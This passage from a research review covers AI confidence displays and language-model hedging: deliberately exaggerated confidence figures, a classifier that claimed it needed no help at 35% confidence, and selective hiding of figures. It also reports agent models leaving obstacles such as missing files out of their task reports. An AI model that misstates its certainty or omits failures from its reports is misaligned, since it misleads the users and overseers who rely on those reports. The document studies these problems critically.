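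All 16 participants were engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, the company that built the system. The comparison also doesn't test whether adapting to the user helps, because both versions adapted. It shows the benefit of a more informative confidence signal in a system that already adapts.

### Choosing when to speak, and saying something false

Okamura and Yamada's indicator always showed the drone's true reliability, and Akash and colleagues' robot varied how much information it gave without making any up. Both systems change which true information reaches the user. Vodrahalli and colleagues' display, by contrast, misstates how likely the advice is to be right, which is what the user thinks it shows.

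*Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* offers a rule for when to show a person the AI's confidence figure. Fukuchi and Yamada's system predicts how likely the person is to hand over a task to the AI with the figure and without it, then compares both predictions with the AI's chance of success. It can leave the figure out when showing it would do little or nothing to bring reliance closer to that chance.

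The researchers tested the system on distorted text that people could read themselves or give to an AI. When figures were left out at random, people made worse choices as the number of figures fell. When the system chose which figures to omit, people chose about as well with fewer. Matching reliance to success is a slightly odd aim, though. If an AI is right 70% of the time and a person 60%, the person should hand over every task, but matching would have them hand over only 70%.

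Fukuchi and Yamada also displayed a less extreme confidence score instead of the AI's best estimate of its chance of success, because a pilot study had found that the less extreme score worked better. Selective display and distortion can therefore occur in the same system.

Showing only some confidence figures can also mislead users, even when every figure shown is true. With system B from the earlier examples, a user who is right 65% of the time alone gets 80 of 100 cases right when both figures are shown. If the designer shows the 90% for the easier cases but hides the 40% for the harder ones, a user who assumes the unlabelled answers are equally reliable will follow them all and get 70 right. A user who treats a missing figure as a warning will still get 80.

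Warmsley and colleagues' classifier comes close to the boundary between choosing what to report and reporting something false. In the first round, it asked for help when its confidence was below 50%, but each ignored request lowered this threshold by five points. After four ignored requests, a label with 35% confidence came with the message "I Do Not Need Assistance". If users take this to mean that the label is probably right, the message is false, though the designers may have intended only to stop the classifier from making requests that nobody answered. The classifier did show its confidence score afterwards, which limits the deception, but too late to help users with that image.

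### Users learn, and users differ

A display that exaggerates by ten points works only until users learn that it exaggerates. In Li and Steyvers' dot experiment, feedback raised people's accuracy with the overconfident AI from 55% to 87%. According to their model, people at first took a stated 50% to mean about a 65% chance that the AI was right. The model's averages imply that, by the end, those with the overconfident AI took a stated 50% to mean about 13%.

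If the user in the opening example learns to subtract ten points and still halves whatever remains above 50%, a displayed 85% feels like 62.5% again. The designer then has to show more than 90% to persuade them. If the user discounts further, the designer soon has no higher figure to show. Users might also apply the discount they learned elsewhere to an honest system's 75%, and so trust it too little.

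A defender of distortion can reply that feedback is rare in many real tasks, and that exaggeration worked when Vodrahalli and colleagues gave users none. But without feedback, users also can't discover an exaggeration that harms them.

Li and Steyvers' result also casts doubt on the claim that people underreact. In the model, participants at first took a stated 75% to mean about 80% and a stated 25% to mean about 46%. They responded too weakly to differences between figures, as the argument assumes, but they read the high figures as slightly higher than stated, so exaggerating those figures would have made the error worse. Prospect theory predicts the opposite error at 75%, perhaps because it describes how people weigh known risks, whereas Li and Steyvers' participants had to guess how much to believe an unfamiliar machine.

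Vodrahalli and colleagues found that British participants responded much like the Americans whose data shaped the display. This is useful evidence that the findings generalize, but both groups were online workers answering the same questions without feedback. The researchers didn't test experts, and they assumed that people's responses would not change with experience.

A designer could fit the distortion to each person instead. Two doctors would then see different probabilities for the same scan, and neither could safely pass the number on to a colleague or a patient.

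The best distortion also depends on what the designer wants the user to gain. Vodrahalli and colleagues improved assisted decisions by making the AI look more confident. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, novices who later worked alone benefited from a display that showed less confidence than the AI's accuracy justified. A hospital that used one display to help trainees diagnose current patients and to teach them judgement might have to choose between those goals.

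### The same tool can sell

Vodrahalli and colleagues chose their display to minimise errors in people's final answers, but they note that this goal is arbitrary and that a designer could give more weight to serious mistakes in high-risk settings. A shop could just as easily choose its display to increase sales instead of accuracy.

The two goals can lead to very different displays. If a product has a 55% chance of suiting a customer, a designer who wants good decisions has little reason to show a high figure. But if higher figures always sell more, a seller who earns the same commission whether or not the product suits the customer does best by showing 100% for everything. A customer who sees "95% match" can't tell which goal the designer had.

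Vodrahalli and colleagues' formula has only two adjustable numbers, so an outside auditor with the original confidence scores could recover the distortion and compare its effects on accuracy and sales. This would be much harder with a system that adapts to each user, because the auditor would need every user's history as well as the formula. The possibility of abuse is a strong reason not to let a company choose the distortion's goal if its income depends on users accepting the system's advice, but it doesn't show that a distortion designed for accuracy is harmful.

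### Is it still deception if it helps?

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead the user, and say that their method isn't currently suitable for practical use. They also suggest viewing the altered confidence as a nudge, a change in presentation that helps people understand the original figure. On this view, the AI has informed a user correctly if they see 85% and act as they should on 75%.

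But a typical nudge, such as putting healthy food at eye level, doesn't misstate any facts, whereas "85% sure" is a false claim that the user can repeat, record or use in a calculation. In the opening example, the false figure also harms the user who understands probabilities, so the designer can't justify it as a translation that everyone needs.

Consent would remove much of this objection. A user might agree to see adjusted figures, just as some people set a clock five minutes fast. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* takes a similar position on teaching displays. It states that its findings don't justify covert misreporting, and that any adjustment should be explicit, serve a stated purpose, and leave the model's calibrated probability available.

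Disclosure may weaken the effect, as it does when a clock's owner remembers that it is five minutes fast, and may also reduce trust in the AI's predictions, as in Li and colleagues' second experiment. A designer who wants people to follow good advice can avoid this problem by giving accurate figures. The system in the opening example could show 75% and add that people working alone are right about 65% of the time. None of the experiments described here compared such a message with an exaggerated figure, so its effect is uncertain, but a skilled user could safely ignore the comparison with people working alone.

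### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

European law restricts some deceptive uses of AI, whatever the designer's motive. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative and deceptive techniques. *Prohibited practices*, by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, lists four conditions that must all hold:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
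- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
- They cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to do so.

Under the Act, the distortion of behaviour must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

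A deliberately exaggerated confidence figure could well meet the second and third conditions, because the designer knows the figure is false and shows it so that some users will decide differently. Good intentions may not be a defence, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban can apply even without an intention to manipulate.

Most of the experiments in this field would not meet the Act's harm condition, since misjudging the period of a painting, for example, does nobody significant harm. A display could cause such harm if it led a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, or perhaps if it pushed a customer into an unaffordable loan. The Act refers to harm to a person or a group, so an improvement in average accuracy would not obviously excuse serious harm to the minority who did worse.

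The ban is harder to apply to unplanned overconfidence. A neural network that states 95% confidence in answers that are right only 70% of the time misleads its users, but its developer may never have chosen a deceptive technique. The case against a company would be stronger if the company had measured the gap, found that the inflated figures increased sales, and kept them for that reason.

The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Inhumain's *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved changes that simplify compliance and, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026), maintain the law's main provisions. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports another ban from 2 December 2026, but it concerns sexual images made without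 consent and child sexual abuse material, so it doesn't affect confidence displays.

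## Matching words to certainty in language models

A designer can lower a classifier's stated confidence from 85% to 75% by changing one number. A language model's answer usually includes no such number, so readers judge the model's confidence from phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but", and from the answer's tone and length.

A phrase can match a model's reliability for one reader and not for another. Suppose a model says "probably" when its answers are right 70% of the time, and its users are right 65% of the time on their own, so they should all follow the model. A user who takes "probably" to mean 75% will follow it, but one who takes it to mean 60% will stick with their own answer.

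Psychologists have studied words for probability, such as "unlikely", for more than fifty years. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people assign widely varying probabilities to the same word. However, a synthesis of 20 studies found that different populations broadly agreed on most of 52 expressions, though not on "possible". A designer can therefore choose words that suit the average reader and still mislead many others.

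### Three kinds of confidence

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, distinguish three kinds of confidence. Internal confidence comes from the probabilities a language model computes for each possible next piece of text, called a token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can compare the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and take the largest as the model's confidence in its answer. Verbalised confidence, which earlier sections called stated confidence, is the confidence the text expresses. Perceived confidence is the confidence a reader infers from the text.

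Researchers can measure how much confidence a phrase expresses by asking readers. Terranova and colleagues asked seven to ten native speakers of each of seven languages to give a lower and an upper limit for how sure an AI sounded in 80 answers. In English, the limits averaged 39% and 61%, a range of about 22 percentage points. Japanese speakers gave the most confident answers lower values than speakers of the other six languages did. However, another language model had written the phrases separately in each language, so some of this difference may come from the phrases rather than the readers.

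If "wording" stands for the confidence a typical reader would infer, a reader's error has three parts:

reader's estimate − accuracy = (reader's estimate − wording) + (wording − internal confidence) + (internal confidence − accuracy)

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and has an average internal confidence of 65%. Its wording sounds 85% sure to most people and 90% sure to one user. That user overestimates the model's accuracy by 30 points, of which 5 come from the user's reading, 20 from the wording, and 5 from the model's internal confidence. Temperature scaling could remove only the 5 points from internal confidence.

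Internal confidence is also harder to define for open-ended answers than for multiple-choice ones. A model can phrase the same claim in many ways, so the probability it assigns to one phrasing isn't the probability that the claim is true. Researchers can ask the model whether its answer is true and measure the probability it assigns to "true", or sample several answers and count how often they agree. Companies often don't give outsiders access to the token probabilities of leading commercial models.

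### How readers overestimate a model

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured the difference between language models' internal and perceived confidence. They tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 on multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini on short trivia questions. All three models are now old.

In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its default explanation. They estimated the probability that the answer was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence. In the second, 179 other people saw explanations that varied in wording and length.

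The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) and discrimination (AUC) of the models' internal confidence and of the readers' estimates. The last column comes from the second experiment and covers only explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence.

| | Model's internal confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5, ECE** | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
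| **PaLM2, ECE** | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| **GPT-4o mini, ECE** | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| **GPT-3.5, AUC** | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| **PaLM2, AUC** | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| **GPT-4o mini, AUC** | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

When readers saw the models' default explanations, they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities separated the two fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, readers were miscalibrated mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy.

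The choice of questions may have exaggerated this. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of the models' internal confidence, which lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 85% on a larger sample to 63%, and GPT-3.5's from 63% to 55%. Someone who knew roughly how often these two models are usually right would have overestimated their accuracy on the selected questions. But the selection barely changed PaLM2's accuracy, and the people who read PaLM2's answers had the largest calibration error.

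The second experiment used nine kinds of explanation. Each began with a version of "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and was long, short or limited to that statement. The long versions had median lengths of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had 9. Readers' estimates followed the stated certainty and also rose with length. The longer text didn't help readers find errors, since AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word ones. The answers were already fixed, so the longer text couldn't have made them more accurate.

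To simulate a model whose wording always matched its confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings from participants who happened to see the appropriate wording. No participant used such a model. For GPT-3.5, the appropriate wording was "not sure" up to an internal confidence of 65%, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above 75%.

They chose these cut-offs to give the best results on the same data, which makes the matched condition look better than it should. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, ECE was 0.203 and AUC was 0.649. Both are still better than with default explanations, but the improvement is only a little over half as large. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, and the gains were similar.

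Asking a model to sound unsure can also change its argument. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. In a long "not sure" version, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions. A short version ended by naming a different option as correct. Some readers may have lost confidence because of the bad physics rather than the hedge, though the nine-word versions don't have this problem.

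Matched wording did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is useful only to someone who has a better source, and participants were only about as accurate as the models. When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

### Hedging when people can check

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. One group had no AI. The others saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half of these answers were wrong. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether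 an answer was wrong.

| | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI without hedges** | 80.9% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| **First-person hedges** | 74.8% | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| **General hedges** | 77.6% | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| **No AI** | 58.4% | 74.2% | 64.7% |

The first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy, while the effects of the general ones were smaller and not significant. (The no-AI group never saw the AI's answers, so its agreement rate shows how often people reached the same answers independently.)

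Random hedges could help because the AI was so unreliable. Among people who saw first-person hedges, a hedge lowered their accuracy by 3.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. By the formula used earlier for low-confidence advice, such hedges stop helping once the AI is right about 69% of the time. General hedges lowered accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 when it was wrong, so they stop helping at about 57%. These estimates are rough, but a model that is right 90% of the time would probably reduce people's accuracy by hedging at random, and would need to hedge mostly on its errors to help.

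First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges). The hedges didn't significantly change how trustworthy people thought it was. A company that wants people to keep using its product therefore has some reason to avoid such hedges.

Kim and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Radensky and colleagues that came closer to testing the effect of matching expressed confidence to reliability. The study varied the calibration of a conversational music recommender that expressed confidence through language and colour. Accurate confidence signals raised trust the most without encouraging overreliance.

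Small changes in a hedge can greatly change how often people rely on an answer, so a designer who treats "pretty sure" and "quite sure" as synonyms could get very different behaviour from users. In a trivia task reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm quite sure it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, so each may rest on only about 25 responses.

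*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing uncertainty in a language model's answer. Marking uncertainty token by token made people agree with the model more, but didn't make them better at detecting its errors. Showing uncertainty for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a pattern like that in Steyvers and colleagues' study. Twenty-eight people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Neither study tested wording matched to internal confidence, so the main remedy Steyvers and colleagues propose still needs to be tested directly on current models.

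### How well newer models' words follow their accuracy

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) recorded how five recent open-weight models hedged without being asked to. Each model answered two versions of 142 factual questions, one complete and one missing a key detail. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

When a question was missing a detail, the models asked for it or declined to answer only about a third of the time. When they did answer, their error rate was 52%, compared with 39% for complete questions. But they hedged about as often in wrong answers to incomplete questions as in wrong answers to complete ones (27% and 22%, not a significant difference).

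Overall, 25% of wrong answers and 11% of right ones contained a hedge. The wording therefore helped only slightly in telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging. How sure the answers sounded was also difficult to measure. The two raters at first agreed only moderately, and reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again.

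Language models can still be overconfident when asked to state their certainty as a number. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy was 79%. Overconfidence grew as questions got harder, because confidence fell more slowly than accuracy. Subtracting nine points from every stated figure would correct the average but leave the models overconfident on the hardest questions.

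In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that correctly answered only 16–29% of a set of ten-option questions stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Their stated confidence was also 25 to 60 points above their internal probabilities, which means much of the error arose when the models put their certainty into words.

Stronger models can have the same fault. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on identifying a teenager's writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so a confidence figure was a better clue to which model had produced it than to whether the answer was right. The task is unusual, and the same models may do better on ordinary facts.

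Even wording that faithfully expressed a model's internal confidence would be limited by the quality of that confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has a well-calibrated confidence signal. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold more than half of its right answers. A user who asked 100 questions would get fewer than 40 answers.

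### How training can separate wording from reliability

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that common tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing never scores worse on average than admitting ignorance.

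A penalty for errors would change this. If each wrong answer cost k points, guessing would pay only when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k/(1 + k)

With a penalty of three points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want to change how influential tests are scored, since adding more tests for made-up answers would leave the incentive to guess in place. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists widely used tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA (science) and SWE-bench (programming).

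This argument explains why a model guesses, but not why its guesses sound sure. A grader that checks only the answer gives "I'm not sure, but it's Canberra" the same mark as "It's Canberra". The confident wording may come from another stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. If people prefer confident answers, the model can get a higher reward by sounding sure about everything, without becoming more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this partly caused their results, and note that people also tend to prefer longer explanations.

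Evidence on how training affects calibration is mixed. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* describes work by Xie and colleagues (2026) in which training on example answers tended to produce calibrated confidence, while training on rewards produced overconfidence. Terranova and colleagues compared 23 versions of open-weight models, some trained to follow instructions and some not. This training worsened the calibration of internal confidence but improved the calibration of hedges and stated percentages. The improvement may partly reflect better instruction-following, because a model that can't follow instructions will also report its confidence poorly when asked.

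Steyvers and colleagues also suggest that a model's explanation sounds sure because the model generates it to fit an answer it has already chosen. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) offers some support. Models gave an answer higher confidence, and were less well calibrated, when the conversation presented it as their own than when it seemed to come from the user. If sycophancy had been the main influence, they should have given higher confidence to the user's answers. Developers might therefore get better confidence estimates by asking a model to judge its answer as if someone else had written it.

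For numbers, developers could reward calibration directly with the Brier score. A model that states confidence c in an answer with probability p of being right has an expected penalty of

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is smallest when c = p, so honesty is the best policy. To apply this to hedges, a developer first has to decide what number each phrase stands for, which brings back the disagreement between readers.

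### When an agent reports on its own work

Language models now often work as agents that carry out long tasks and then report what they did. The user may read only the report. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

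A report can overstate success by leaving something out, even if it states no confidence. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise five files and it can't find one of them. If it summarises the other four without mentioning the missing file, the report may contain no false statements or claims of certainty, but the user will probably assume that it covers all five. The average gap and ECE can't measure this fault because both compare stated confidence with results. An evaluator has to compare the report with a record of what happened.

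The effect on trust can still be large, because users assume nothing went wrong when a report mentions no problems. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle on 30% of its tasks. It succeeds on 20% of those tasks and 95% of the rest. The table shows how often it succeeds when its report mentions no obstacle.

| Obstacles left out of reports | Success when the report mentions none |
|---|---|
| **None** | 95% |
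| **One in ten** | 92% |
| **Half** | 82% |
| **All** | 72.5% |

A user who has learned to expect 95% reliability from a clean report would overestimate reliability by 13 percentage points if the agent left out half the obstacles it met. Instructions that cut omissions from half to one in ten would remove most of that error, but only where developers include them, and the same model may run in other products without them.

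Adding "I'm 82% sure this worked" to each clean report would make the stated confidence match the average success rate, but the user still wouldn't know which file was missing, which they can often fix in a minute.

### Words against numbers

A designer choosing between "I'm fairly sure" and "75%" has little evidence to go on. In *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies, published from January 2023 to June 2025, on how design affects trust in AI. Twenty concerned explanations and only three concerned the system's confidence. Of those three, one tested different phrases and another tested different numbers, but none directly compared phrases with numbers. All three used simulated AI systems.

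Abramson and colleagues conclude that calibrated expressions of uncertainty support more appropriate reliance, which is a broad conclusion to draw from three studies. Their search terms centred on trust and its measurement, so they may have missed studies that asked people for probabilities instead. Steyvers and colleagues published a study of that kind during the period, but they too tested only words.

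Results differ on whether language models express their certainty better in words or in numbers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trained one model to hedge and another to give numbers. The numbers matched internal confidence slightly better, scoring 0.78 to 0.81 on three sets of questions, compared with 0.76 to 0.78 for the hedges. Terranova and colleagues found that hedges were better calibrated than percentages, but they compared both with accuracy rather than internal confidence, and used models that weren't specially trained to give either. Neither study had people make decisions using the two formats.

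In Microsoft's design guidance, which draws on Kim and colleagues' study, numerical and verbal expressions of uncertainty are variants of one technique. Examples include "I am 60% confident that…" and "I'm not sure, but it seems…". According to the guidance, attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and designers should test them with their own users.

A direct test would show two groups the same answers from the same model, one with percentages and the other with phrases that earlier readers had taken, on average, to mean those percentages. Researchers could then compare the groups' d′, a measure of how well they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. They would need to run the test both with and without feedback, because people who see the outcomes might learn how often that model is right when it says "fairly sure".
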